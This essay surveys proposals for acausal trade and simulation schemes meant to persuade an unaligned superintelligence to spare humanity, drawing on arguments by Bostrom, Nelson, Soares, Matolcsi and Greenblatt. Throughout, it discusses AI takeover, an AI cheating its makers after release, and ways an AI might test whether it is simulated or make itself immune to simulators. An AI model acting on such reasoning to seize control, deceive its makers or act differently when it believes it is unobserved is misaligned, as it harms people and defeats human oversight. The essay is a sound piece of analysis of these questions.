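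Bostrom explains why human DNA would fail as a recipe, even though AIs from civilisations like ours could find it in their own history. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, and a universe large enough for somebody else to have it would also contain AIs that want almost every other possible DNA sequence. An alien AI could then make nearly any sequence and expect to please someone, so the recipe would not identify partners like us.

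The trade runs into problems when there are many AIs on either side. If too many alien AIs make the cookie, each one's share of influence shrinks until the cookie is barely worth making, so Bostrom would count only a limited number of the nearest ones. If many AIs want cookies, alien AIs may make every kind anyway, and our AI could enjoy them without giving anything in return. He suggests counting a cookie only if someone made it in order to trade with our AI, which brings back the problem of defining a counterfactual.

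Bostrom also estimates what humans might get if their AI turned out to want mainly paperclips. Suppose it controls 10¹¹ galaxies and values

paperclips × (1 + 0.1 × share of independent AIs that make a cookie).

If no AI would otherwise make one, persuading 1% of them to do so raises this value by 0.1%, so the AI would give up as many as 10⁸ galaxies to persuade them. Suppose that the alien AIs capture 1% of that amount, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humans would then get 100 galaxies. Bostrom's answer is 1,000 because he puts the most the AI would give up at 10⁹ galaxies, ten times what his formula implies. The three assumed figures of 1% are illustrative, and humans have never observed an alien AI that could help estimate them.

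## Could an AI project that wins buy concessions from one that loses?

Nobody knows what the alien AIs in Bostrom's proposal would want, but it is easier to guess what people would want. Suppose an AI project loses, and an AI that wants only paperclips takes over the world. Had things gone differently, a similar project might have won, and its makers' descendants might control billions of galaxies. Those descendants could give a paperclip AI a few planets in exchange for the AI in the losing world leaving people alive.

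### From deterrence to trade

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of this idea on the SL4 message board in 2007. People who built a friendly AI would simulate the unfriendly AIs they might have built instead, and would shut down any that destroyed its makers. In a typical example, an unfriendly AI wants to finish a long calculation and could do so slightly more reliably by turning the Earth into computer hardware. If it can't tell whether it is in a simulation, it may do better to leave the Earth alone, because if it is in one, the simulators will then let it finish.

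Nelson later listed the plan's weaknesses in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). He also suggested making a promise before anyone knew its details. Under his "Open Promise", the winners would ask a friendly AI whether there was a promise they would have been wise to make and, if so, keep it. Keeping it could use no more than about 1/100,000 of their resources, and making it had to improve humanity's prospects by at least the same proportion. For example, cutting the chance of destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would qualify.

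Other participants soon turned the threat into a form of cooperation, in which friendly and unfriendly AIs simulate one another and each gives the other some of what it wants, so neither has to move first. The idea recurred in new forms, such as Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, which is meant for an AI to read early in its development. It offers around 40 arguments for sparing humanity, many of which resemble Pascal's wager.

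Nate Soares argues against such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). An FDT agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. Suppose an AI in a sealed computer offers its makers half the universe if they release it, and they see a 50% chance that it will keep its word. The makers may prefer an expected quarter of the universe to waiting for a competitor's AI to escape. But they can't tell whether the AI means to cheat, so they would release it either way, and it loses nothing by cheating. Soares adds that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to enforce the deal could probably build a friendly AI instead.

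He also considers a plan in which the makers promise that if the AI gives them half the universe, they will use their half to run many simulated copies of the AI and give it 1% of the universe as a reward. The AI gets the whole universe if it refuses and 51% if it accepts. Extra copies don't help, because the makers can run them only if the AI has already given up far more than it will get back.

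David Matolcsi accepts that argument in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), but in his plan the compensation comes from worlds where a project won without any such deal, and the AI has to give up only one planet.

### Ten planets for one

The winners begin by simulating societies that are about to build a very capable AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that has just become able to take over the world. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the winners can use real planets with fake stars and tiny robots that watch what happens.

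When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the winners see how it treats its makers. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it never harms people and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it tries to find out first.

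The winners give 10 planets in the real universe to an AI that passes, and it can use them for almost anything except torture. They stop an AI that fails, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

An AI that takes over in reality faces the same choice and doesn't know that it is real. If it makes the change, it can still conquer everything beyond Earth. As it expands, it will become more confident that it is real, since few simulators would bother to simulate so much space. But by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

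Matolcsi would also reward partial compliance. He would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give 2 planets to an AI that permanently left some people alive and free. He would add 10 planets for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't really object to. All these numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the AI maximises the expected number of planets it controls in the real universe, and its credence that it is in one of these simulations is q. Sparing the Earth loses it 1 planet if it is real and gains it 10 if it isn't, so it should accept when

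10q > 1 − q,

which means that q must be above 1/11, or about 9%.

The winners can raise q by running more simulations. Let w be the AI's credence that a project like its makers' won, and let N be the number of simulations the winners run. An AI that counts runs as thirders do then has

q = wN / (wN + 1 − w).

If w is 1%, q is 1% with a single simulation, and the AI refuses. With 10 simulations, q is just over 9%, barely enough for it to agree, and with 1,000 it is about 91%. A double halver's credence would stay at 1% however many simulations the winners ran.

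### When the number of simulations matters

An updateless AI can ignore q. It compares the total payment in worlds where a project won with the total cost in worlds where one lost, weighting each by its prior. If T is the total number of planets the winners pay, sparing the Earth is the better policy when

w × T > (1 − w) × 1.

With one simulation and a payment of 10 planets, the threshold for w is again 1/11. If w is 1/2, the policy's expected gain is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 planets.

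This AI would accept even if it could prove it was real, as long as it cared about planets in the other world. The winners wouldn't have to fool it, or even simulate it, if they could predict its choice another way. That would avoid a moral problem, since the original plan may require creating conscious beings. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated people to be unconscious replicas or volunteers playing a part. Failing that, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

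The formula contains no N, so only the total number of planets given away matters. Suppose w is 1% and the winners can give away 10 million planets. They could give all of them to one simulated AI or 10 to each of a million simulated AIs.

| | One AI paid 10 million planets | A million AIs paid 10 planets each |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment | 10 million planets | 10 million planets |
| Expected gain for an updateless AI | about 100,000 planets | about 100,000 planets |
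| Thirder's credence in being simulated | 1% | 99.99% |
| Prize for an AI that is simulated | 10 million planets | 10 planets |

A thirder that reasons causally and values every planet equally will accept either arrangement, because its expected gain is about 100,000 times its expected loss in both. In the first column it has a small chance of a very large reward, and in the second it is almost certain of a modest one. Running more simulations can't trick this AI into a bad deal, because the winners have to reward every copy that accepts.

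The number of simulations does matter to an AI that considers only what it will receive itself and has little use for a large prize. Suppose it values its first 10 extra planets fully and any more at nothing. With one simulation, it has a 1% chance of something worth 10, for an expected gain of 0.1 against an expected loss of 0.99, so it refuses. With a million simulations, it accepts. An AI that ignores anything it considers unlikely might also accept only when there are a million simulations.

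In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Soares argued that the number of simulations made no difference. Matolcsi agreed for updateless AIs that maximise expected utility, but he doubted that the first AI to take over would necessarily be one. Spreading the same planets over many simulations requires few extra resources from the winners, so he would do it in case the AI reasons differently.

Soares at first misread the offer as a request for the whole universe, and he argued that running many simulations wouldn't make that trade worthwhile for the AI. He supposed that humans win in one world in a billion and simulate the AI a trillion times there. The AI would then think it was about 1,000 times as likely to be simulated as real. But everything the winners own, weighted by the one-in-a-billion chance of winning, would be worth far less to the AI than the universe it already had. Soares accepted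 that this objection fails if the winners ask for only one planet.

Everything given in exchange for concessions has to come from worlds where somebody wins. If w is zero, no arrangement works, and the smaller w is, the more the winners have to give for each concession. How small w could be is a separate dispute.

### Rival simulations

An unfriendly AI that takes over could run its own simulations to persuade young AIs to refuse. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay pointed out that such an AI would have a large advantage if humans rarely won. If humans win in 1% of worlds and run a million simulations in each, the AIs that take over in the other 99% would need to run only about 10,000 each to match the total. Their simulations could also be short and crude, since they would have to fool only a young AI.

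To counter the humans' offer, the rivals would have to reward AIs that refuse it, not just match the number of simulations. If the rival simulations offer no reward, a young AI gains or loses nothing by what it does in them. It is still weighing a loss of 1 planet if it is real against a gain of 10 if it is in a simulation run by humans, and the rival simulations don't change the ratio between the probabilities of those two cases.

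Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid them, because some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't. But he overlooks that a paperclip AI could sacrifice little by giving its simulated younger self planets that it was going to fill with paperclips anyway. A young AI that cared about the total number of paperclips would ignore the gift, since those paperclips would exist whatever it did. But the gift might influence an AI that cared only about what it received itself.

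The commenter also doubted that simulations could improve on ordinary bargaining. If Alice and Bob would otherwise fight over a pie and Bob has a small chance of winning, he can expect to negotiate a share roughly equal to that chance. Humans with a small chance of winning would likewise get a small share, which might keep them alive for a billion years or only an hour. Another commenter replied that one part in 100 million of the universe would probably be enough. The size of the share therefore matters less than how much the AI would have to give up to leave people alive.

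### Simulators with other aims

An AI that thinks it is in a simulation still has to guess what the simulators want. Soares asks why they wouldn't reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. He suspects that people imagine simulators who reward kindness to humans because those people want things to turn out all right.

Matolcsi answers that whoever simulates the Earth just as people are building a powerful AI is probably interested in that moment. Descendants of those people are the obvious candidates. He accepts that unfriendly AIs might also simulate it, but thinks a human civilisation would have at least as much reason to. This seems reasonable for an AI that human engineers built, although it only ranks the possible simulators, without giving the AI probabilities for them.

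A commenter asked why people shouldn't make the same concession to crows, since the descendants of crows might rule some worlds and reward us for treating crows well. Matolcsi thought this less likely, because no crow ever worried that primates would take over and resolved to do something about it. But people who live through the creation of powerful AI may remember being afraid for their families.

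Soares raised another difficulty in the comments. The AI that takes over might have almost any goal, such as making paperclips or gold obelisks, and the winners can't know which AI killed the people they hope to save. But they don't have to compensate every possible AI. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goals, and each winner picks one at random and gives 10 planets to a simulated AI with that goal. An obelisk-making AI then loses a planet in one in 1,000 of the losing worlds and gains 10 planets in one in 1,000 of the winning worlds. Its ratio of gains to losses is the same as if making obelisks were the only possible goal.

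The trade works only if the winners pick goals for the simulated AIs about as often as those goals really occur. Soares first argued that they couldn't. A civilisation can easily invent plausible AIs, but most of them would be AIs that almost never arise, so little of what the winners offered would reach the ones that do. Matolcsi persuaded him that this was wrong while they were working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed. If the AIs can't tell whether they are real or simulated, they should all accept, even if the simulated ones have different goals from the real ones. The winners could also wait until a species in their own region of space was about to build an unfriendly AI, and use that AI as a sample.

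Soares still thought the scheme was a roundabout way for aliens to buy people from an AI. Nearby aliens could openly buy the AI's makers for one star and give them a second, instead of hiding and paying the AI two stars for giving its makers one. He therefore expected any survivors' future to depend largely on what their buyers wanted, but he conceded that the share of buyers acting on something like a bargain might not be tiny.

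Other buyers might also outbid humans, but Matolcsi expects few of them to care about the Earth in particular. An AI that just wants more planets has no reason to offer more for the Earth than for any other planet.

### What it costs to leave people alive

The Earth is a very small part of what the AI could have. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the sunlight the AI would give up by sparing Earth to a small part of a billionaire's fortune. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of $170 billion is about $77, and the billionaire still won't give you $77 just because he can afford to. This is an argument against expecting the AI to be generous, but Matolcsi's winners are offering it something in return.

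The greater loss may be from delay. An AI that didn't have to keep the Earth habitable could use the whole planet as a factory for its first space probes. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, extra energy early on could speed up the AI's thinking, its designs or the probes themselves. As the universe expands, galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach, so a faster start would let the AI reach more of them.

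Matolcsi uses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Expanding alien civilisations could increase the loss by taking territory in the meantime. He argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise somebody would already have colonised the Earth. On that assumption, the loss from a year's delay is at most one part in 100 million.

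That is far more than a planet, but a rich civilisation could still give it up. Suppose that sparing people delays the AI by a year and that the winners give up one part in 10 million of their universe. This is again ten times what the AI loses from the delay, so an updateless AI accepts if w is above 1/11. If w were 1%, the winners would have to give up about one part in a million.

These figures leave out the danger that, while people remain free to build things, another AI could challenge the one that has just taken over. A commenter thought this risk would matter much more to the AI than the lost galaxies. Matolcsi agrees that the offer wouldn't prevent violence during the takeover. An AI that could improve its chances of ruling the universe by attacking a powerful country would do so, since it would lose only part of the 10 planets it was offered. He sees less reason for it to hunt down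 everyone in Argentina afterwards.

An updateless AI also has to decide, during or soon after the takeover, whether to spare people, and it may not yet be able to predict what the winners in another world would do. It could avoid deciding too early by keeping everyone alive until it understood the question better, then killing them if the deal looked bad. But it would still suffer most of the losses from delay, and it would fail Matolcsi's test, which requires a permanent change before the AI becomes much more intelligent.

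### Can the AI tell that it is real?

Soares thinks an AI would recognise the real world when it got there, because reality contains much more computing power than any simulation its makers could run. The AI could test this by trying to factor very large numbers. It might also make some exceptionally clever trades and watch how the stock market reacted, which would be hard to fake without simulating many human brains.

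These tests would probably expose a simulation built by people today. They are less convincing against a civilisation that controls galaxies, because the AI doesn't know how much computing power exists outside its world, or even which laws of physics apply there. Matolcsi adds that the simulators could alter what the AI perceives or how it reasons, although he isn't sure this would be ethical. The simulators could also simulate smaller universes, so that an AI in a universe like ours would suspect there was a much larger one outside.

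An AI could make itself unable to consider whether it is in a simulation. Nelson noted in 2007 that its makers might do this for it, by building in the assumption that its world is not a simulation. A critic of his proposal argued that the AI would have a reason to do it to itself, because simulators who looked inside it would see that no threat could affect it.

Suppose an AI that wants to finish its calculation has a 99% chance of succeeding in reality if it destroys the Earth and a 98% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that the simulators shut down any AI that has made itself deaf to them. Its chance of success is then 0.99 × (1 − q) if it makes itself deaf and 0.98 if it listens. It should make itself deaf only if q is below about 1%.

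The AI might reply that the simulators probably won't shut down an AI that they already know won't respond, since doing so would be pointless. This partly answers a threat, but it doesn't answer the offer of 10 planets, because the winners keep more for themselves by giving nothing to an AI that can't accept.

### Offers and threats

Soares uses "threat" to mean a commitment to harm an agent in order to change what it does, even though carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. He expects an FDT agent to ignore threats, because an agent that gave in would attract more of them. Claiming to be irrational enough to carry out the threat anyway wouldn't help. If it did, other agents would make themselves irrational and demand everything the FDT agent had.

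His example is an AI that cares only about its own experiences. The winners run many copies of it and make the copies miserable unless they behave. Suppose the AI gives every run equal weight and would get a reward of 1 in reality. If the winners add 99 copies and give each a reward of 0, the AI's average reward falls from 1 to 0.01. This is a threat, because the AI would have been better off if nobody had simulated it.

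A useful test is therefore to compare the AI's position with what it would have been if the winners had done nothing. An AI that wants planets gets none from the winners if they run no simulations, none if they run them and it refuses, and 10 if it accepts, so the offer can't leave it worse off. Matolcsi also opposes threatening AIs on moral grounds, which is one reason he would let an AI that refused keep running on a server.

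The same arrangement could still be a threat to an AI with different values. An AI that wanted as many surviving copies as possible would welcome the extra runs, but one that wanted the largest possible share of its copies to thrive might resent them, because copies retired on a server would lower that share. Soares made this point in the comments. The winners would have to know what an AI cared about to be sure they were making it an offer rather than a threat.

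Some AIs might have goals that the winners couldn't ethically support. Matolcsi mentions an AI that loves fox hunting and suggests giving it 30 planets instead of 10 if it agrees to hunt robot foxes. He accepts that no compromise may be possible with an AI that wants something worse.

### Would the winners pay?

By the time the winners have to pay, they are safe. Nelson warned of a "credibility gap", in which people endorse the plan beforehand but lose interest afterwards, or do the least they can and call it enough. An AI that expects this will discount the offer. If it thinks the winners will pay with probability k, it should accept when

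10kq > 1 − q.

| Chance that the winners pay | Credence in being simulated needed to accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |

The deal can therefore still work if the AI has some doubt about the winners. They can also make up for that doubt by offering more planets or running more simulations, but the AI has to believe that they would do that too.

Matolcsi said he wanted to bind his future self because he feared that a million years of safety would turn him into a utilitarian who found the trade wasteful. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all his money on comics when he grows up, a vow the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep the promise if it took only one part in 100 million of his money. The commenter answered that people with plenty of money hardly notice such a sum, but people who valued every star equally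 would feel the full loss.

Another commenter advised against promising anything so specific, since trades of this kind could expose people to blackmail in ways that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi largely agreed, and instead promised to support the plan and contribute to it if no serious new objection appeared and it still required a small fraction of the universe.

The plan doesn't need everyone's support. If people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million of it. Soares suggested that the winners might get more value from one large universe than from two small ones, and so decide not to trade. That wouldn't stop the plan if some people disagreed with him and were free to spend their own shares.

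Whether the trade makes sense also depends on what the winners want to buy. Several commenters thought the winners would do better to use the 10 planets they are offering to create 10 new Earths at home. That is clearly the better option for somebody who wants as many happy lives as possible, and Matolcsi accepts that total utilitarians should consider the trade a bad deal. It appeals to people who specifically want to prevent the deaths of those living in the losing world, which is why Matolcsi says he supports it.

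### Would an AI respond to such a distant reward?

The updateless calculation describes what an updateless AI would do, but the AI that takes over may not be updateless. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can maximise expected utility by its own standards without helping the agents that follow it acquire resources. Competition between AIs therefore might not favour those that trade with other worlds.

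Nelson observed that people never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and he thought the same might be true of other powerful minds. Matolcsi also takes seriously the possibility that an AI might refuse to give up a planet it can see for the sake of simulators it can't, even if accepting the deal would be in its interest. He guesses that an AI with that attitude would struggle to carry out a complicated takeover, but notes that some shrewd politicians would never listen to such an argument.

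A commenter had the opposite worry, that an AI that accepted offers from unseen simulators might accept them from anyone, and somebody would exploit it before it could take over. Matolcsi's offer differs from a swindle because it gives the AI more than the AI would give up, but the AI can't check that the promised planets exist, and a swindler could make the same promise.

By early 2026, people were also asking whether AIs trained to seek reward would respond to incentives this far away. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* uses the example of a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer only if it thinks obeying is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or if there is spilled food nearby, hunger makes it less obedient. An AI that has taken over may be in a similar position, because it can probably control its own reward directly.

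Matolcsi thinks the winners could ask more of an AI like this, because it needs only a little of the universe and would lose everything if the simulators switched it off. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human aims and would protect it. If it merely spared people, it would have a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed them needlessly, at most 25%. In a simulation, handing over power therefore raises the AI's chance of survival by 50 percentage points compared with merely sparing people. If handing over power in reality would lower that chance by 5 points, the AI should do it if q is above 1/11.

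However, other simulators could make the same AI a similar offer and ask it to hand power to someone else. Several commenters expected this competition to leave humans with little more than the value of what they gave in return. Matolcsi came to agree that this more ambitious deal would probably fail, though he still saw some chance that the AI would think of human simulators first.

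## Which probability sets the price, a credence or a branch weight?

The number of planets the winners must give up to save the Earth depends on w, the weight of the worlds where somebody wins. An updateless AI will spare the Earth only if the winners give up more than (1 − w)/w planets for each planet it loses. That is 4 planets if w is 20%, but about a million if w is one in a million. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi, Soares and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued about how small w could be. Much of their disagreement depends on whether w should be somebody's credence that a project will win or the branch weight of the outcomes in which it does.

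### When the outcome is almost settled

Soares pointed out that a 20% credence in success doesn't mean that 20% of the branches starting from the present succeed. He suspected that the outcome was already close to settled, though we don't know which way. For example, someone might be 50% sure that building a friendly AI is easy enough for our civilisation to manage, and 50% sure that it is far too hard. In the first case nearly every branch succeeds, and in the second almost none does. Her credence in success is 50%, but she doesn't believe that close to half of the branches succeed.

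This makes the trade less promising, because nearly all the people who need rescuing are in the case where the problem is too hard. If only other branches of the same history can rescue them, they depend on the very few branches that succeed anyway.

Soares illustrated how bad this could be with a case in which victory would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The winning branches have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². An AI that values all stars equally would give up a star only in exchange for about 4 × 10²² stars in the winning branches, and Soares took that to be all the stars the winners had. Bob's deal with Alice had a similar limit, where the rarer agent eventually ran out of resources.

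The trade can fail well before this point if sparing people delays the AI's expansion. Matolcsi put the loss from a year's delay at up to one part in 100 million of the universe. The table assumes a universe of 4 × 10²² stars, so that loss is up to 4 × 10¹⁴ stars.

| Weight of the winning branches | Most they could pay for in each losing branch | Enough to cover a year's delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 10²² stars | Yes |
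| 1 in a million | 4 × 10¹⁶ stars | Yes, for 1% of all they own |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4 × 10¹² stars | No |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 4 × 10⁹ stars | No |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 1 star | No |

### Could one person's birth make a difference?

Matolcsi found a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵ hard to believe, even for branches that split only five years before a takeover. In that time, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development, or El Salvador might legalise experiments on designer babies that turn out to work. He also asked why Soares worked on AI safety rather than buying bed nets to prevent malaria if the outcome was so hard to change. Soares replied that it makes sense to act even in a deterministic universe if you don't know how things will turn out. That is a good reason not to give up, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's question about how large an effect one person could have.

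Greenblatt supposed that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. If the difference were much smaller, Soares might do better to work on something else. Whether Soares was conceived depended on tiny chance events, which Greenblatt counted as roughly one quantum coin toss about 35 years earlier. A single toss can therefore change the weight of the winning branches by around one in 10 billion, which is trillions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

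He applied the same reasoning to branches that split only ten years ago. Ten lucky tosses might spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. If his career lasts 20 years, that week accounts for about a thousandth of his total effect, or one in 10 trillion. Ten tosses all land the right way about once in a thousand tries, so the winning weight would still be around 10⁻¹⁶, millions of times above the threshold.

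Greenblatt noticed a gap in this argument. The figure of one in 10 billion is an average over everything Soares is unsure about, including how hard the problem is, and the effect could come almost entirely from a few cases. Suppose he gives 49.5% to the problem being easy, 49.5% to it being hopeless, with a winning weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and 1% to a close contest, won in half the branches. If his work raises the winning weight by one in 100 million in the close contest and has no effect in the other two cases, its average effect is one in 10 billion. But about 99% of his probability of takeover comes from the hopeless case, where the winners have too little weight to buy a star.

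The argument therefore shows that anyone who expects to make a difference must give some credence to a contest that could go either way. It doesn't show that people in a hopeless position have rich counterparts nearby. Even if it did, a weight of one in 10 billion is too low to make a year's delay worthwhile, and Greenblatt agreed that a weight that low would make trade difficult.

Soares agreed that the winning weight, starting from now, is above 2⁻⁷⁵ in some of the cases he finds plausible, and said his choices matter because of those cases. He thought 75 tosses would very likely have been enough if they had begun 50 years ago, because they could have changed who was born. But he guessed that if the Earth is doomed, 75 tosses starting now would not save it, though he hadn't considered this in detail and was open to argument.

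Soares meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as the weight below which a whole universe is no longer enough to buy a star, not as an estimate. When he called the weight obviously lower than that, he was thinking of people who can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories coming towards them. Matolcsi had taken his phrase "last minute" to mean the last 60 seconds, but Soares had deliberately chosen an expression that could cover any length of time.

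### How far back should the branches split?

Soares described a range of possible rescuers. The closest are people almost identical to those who died. They remember the same lives and badly want to save them, but their branches split off so recently that hardly any of them win. The broadest group is all evolved life. Much of it may have won, but it has an enormous number of failed civilisations to consider and no special attachment to ours.

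He guessed that the points of no return come weeks, months or years before a takeover, not decades. Going back further makes many more histories possible. He said he had no idea how many lucky events in the 1880s it would take to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science.

Matolcsi thought the relevant split could be as early as 200 years ago, because the winners only have to be similar enough to us that someone among them would also worry about AI and think of the same plan. He argued that having more losers to rescue is not a problem in itself, because an earlier split also brings in more winners and only the ratio of winners to losers matters.

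He is right about the ratio, but winners can care less about the losers when the split is older. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in 10²⁰ of the branches that split last year wins, compared with one in 1,000 of those that split 50 years ago. If the winners in the older group care a tenth as much about us, they are still equivalent to one fully committed winner in every 10,000 branches, far more than one in 10²⁰. Greenblatt guessed that the discount for a split 35 years ago would probably be less than tenfold, because many people would have been alive then and would care about the other versions of themselves and their children.

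Some people are much less willing to identify with their counterparts. Soares watched a friend gamble for a treat with a quantum coin, lose, and mourn that somebody else would get to eat it. If someone who split off a few seconds ago counts as a different person, then so does a rescuer who branched off decades ago.

The date of the split also affects whether our own promises help. Matolcsi thought that people who decide now to pay if they win have some claim to be saving themselves, because their counterparts reason in much the same way. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman rescue a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for distant civilisations but not for branches that contain genetic copies of people alive today.

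Greenblatt, who had proposed the insurance for ten-year-olds, extended the pool to aliens. In his simplest example, there are three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. If every planet that keeps control pays to save those that lose it, everybody survives unless all three lose control, which has a 12.5% chance. But if the same fact about AI decides the outcome for all three, they keep or lose control together, so the chance of disaster stays at 50% and the insurance is worthless.

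Soares expected failures to be strongly correlated among civilisations that look about as competent as ours. Greenblatt answered that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in 1,000 such civilisations would probably keep control. Soares calculated that if one civilisation in 1,000 wins, each winner spends a millionth of its resources, and the AIs demand 1,000 times what they give up, the losers get about a trillionth of a universe, or 40 billion of its 4 × 10²² stars. That is easily enough for one planet, but only a ten-thousandth of Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay.

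### Finding losers who really existed

Winners who branched off long ago know little about who lost. Soares compared their problem to reconstructing the history of a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. Almost none of the plausible arrangements someone could easily make up for the gas today would return to the corner if time ran backwards, so almost none could be the real one. Likewise, the winners could easily imagine a convincing lost civilisation that has practically no weight on any branch.

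Suppose that for every real losing civilisation, the winners can't rule out 2⁵⁰ imaginary ones. Then only one payment in 2⁵⁰ benefits somebody real. If about one branch in 2³⁰ (one in a billion) wins, the two factors multiply to 2⁻⁸⁰, so the winners couldn't buy a star with their entire universe. Soares thought that narrowing the possibilities this far would be an impressive feat, and that there could easily be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ imaginary civilisations for each real one.

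A commenter hoped that mistakes in resurrecting people would cancel out across branches. A person who tries to resurrect a friend from a random file will almost certainly create somebody else, but people in other branches are making random files too, and one of them may create the friend. This works if each wrong guess matches someone who existed in another branch, but Soares objected that most guesses match nobody.

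Matolcsi replied with a case that has no other branches. There are two AIs, one real and one simulated. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and neither can tell which of them is real. God tells them that the simulated AI will get 10 real planets if it gives up one simulated planet, while the real AI will get nothing in return if it gives up a planet. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, although the simulated AI is nothing like a copy of the real one.

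Soares thought the result depended on God telling the AIs that there were only two of them. Without that assurance, an AI would compare two explanations of what it sees: it is on a real branch, or it is one of the 2ᴺ equally plausible AIs that somebody could have chosen to simulate. The second explanation has to account for why the simulators chose this particular AI, so Soares reduced its probability by a factor of 2ᴺ. The winners don't have the resources to run enough simulations to offset that reduction.

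Matolcsi answered that the real AI is just as ignorant about which civilisations physics produces. Suppose civilisations keep control in half of all branches and run two simulations each time. If an AI knows only this and that its civilisation has one planet, it should have a credence of 2/3 that it is simulated. It then learns how strong gravity is, how many eyes its makers have, and so on. If each fact is as surprising in reality as in a simulation, the AI's credence should stay at 2/3.

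Neither could persuade the other, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of judges they both trusted. They were still working out the terms when Soares withdrew his objection. One of his reasons was that the simulations themselves run on real branches, so AIs that accept the trade control more in total.

He still thought the plan amounted to a sale to nearby aliens, and the price of such a sale depends on how many aliens are within reach, not on how often people like us win. Matolcsi wanted to simulate invented civilisations as well, since an AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens were within its reach.

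Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much, because most of the histories that simulators consider plausible never happen on any real branch. An ideal reasoner that could detect the slightest flaw would expect a simulation to differ from the real history of some branch, and could conclude that it was real if it found no such difference. The commenter wasn't sure how far this applied to reasoners with limited computing power. Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence this way, but thought the point hardly mattered because nearby aliens could still buy people. The objection is also weaker against Matolcsi's plan, because a young AI has to choose before it can run such a test.

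### Deciding before the answer is known

Even if friendly AI is far too hard for us, an AI that has just taken over may not know this. Suppose it is 50% sure that the problem was easy and 50% sure that it was hopeless, and that the winners offer 10 planets for one. If it has to choose now, sparing the Earth has an expected gain of 4.5 planets. If it first works out that the problem was hopeless, the expected gain is almost exactly −1, and it refuses unless it is updateless about that fact too. Which probability sets the price therefore depends partly on when the AI decides. One commenter argued that an AI can't be certain in advance that humans would have failed, because it has to learn how clever they are, so the winners could require it to commit before finding out. The reply was that in ordinary acausal trade, superintelligent AIs can think for as long as they like before they negotiate.

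Matolcsi suggested simulating civilisations even more disorganised than ours. An AI that noticed how badly its makers had performed could then suspect that it was in one of these simulations, run by much more competent people. Greenblatt thought this would influence only AIs that followed CDT or reasoned poorly. Matolcsi saw it as insurance, in which competent civilisations help incompetent ones because each decided before knowing which kind it was.

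The credence sets the price only if the winners also ignore what they have learned. If they won because the problem was easy, the losers they promised to help have almost no weight on any branch. The winners are then like someone who has calculated the digit of pi and is asked to pay for the case in which the digit was different.

A third participant in the insurance debate thought the agents on both sides would take account of the physical facts about a civilisation's history, but not the logical facts that determine whether a civilisation with that history succeeds. The price would then reflect an ordinary credence in success instead of 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt had guessed that Soares's credence was around 15%. The third participant gave humanity about a 30% chance of surviving to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance if no cheaper way of surviving worked.

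Soares doubted that an agent could set aside its own competence as easily as a digit of pi, because competence is tied to how it reasons about everything else. The participant answered that a friendly AI would make the trade on the civilisation's behalf, and could reason well even if its makers had only just managed to build it. That answers the worry about competence, but the winners still need a reason to give up real planets for losers they now know to be practically non-existent.

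### Splitting the branches on purpose

If people can't tell which strategy will work, they could try different ones in different branches. An earlier version of this idea addresses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations. One explanation is that they all destroyed themselves, and if they reasoned as we do, our most sensible plan may be the one that killed them. *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* therefore proposes making some major decisions at random. If about 100 civilisations have already died, it recommends around seven random choices between two options, since these have 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes. This would give at best about a 1% chance of survival.

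A commenter on the essay compared the problem to an exam in which students guess which fruit the examiner is thinking of. The commenter first insisted that naming the most likely fruit still available must be best, then realised that UDT can favour a random answer when a student doesn't know how many others have tried.

Suppose the answer is apple with probability 60% and banana with probability 40%, and two students who think alike have to guess separately. If both say apple, the chance that at least one is right is 60%. If each says apple with probability 60% and banana otherwise, that chance rises to 76%. But the expected number of correct answers falls from 1.2 to 1.04, so random guessing is worthwhile only if the first correct answer is worth much more than the second.

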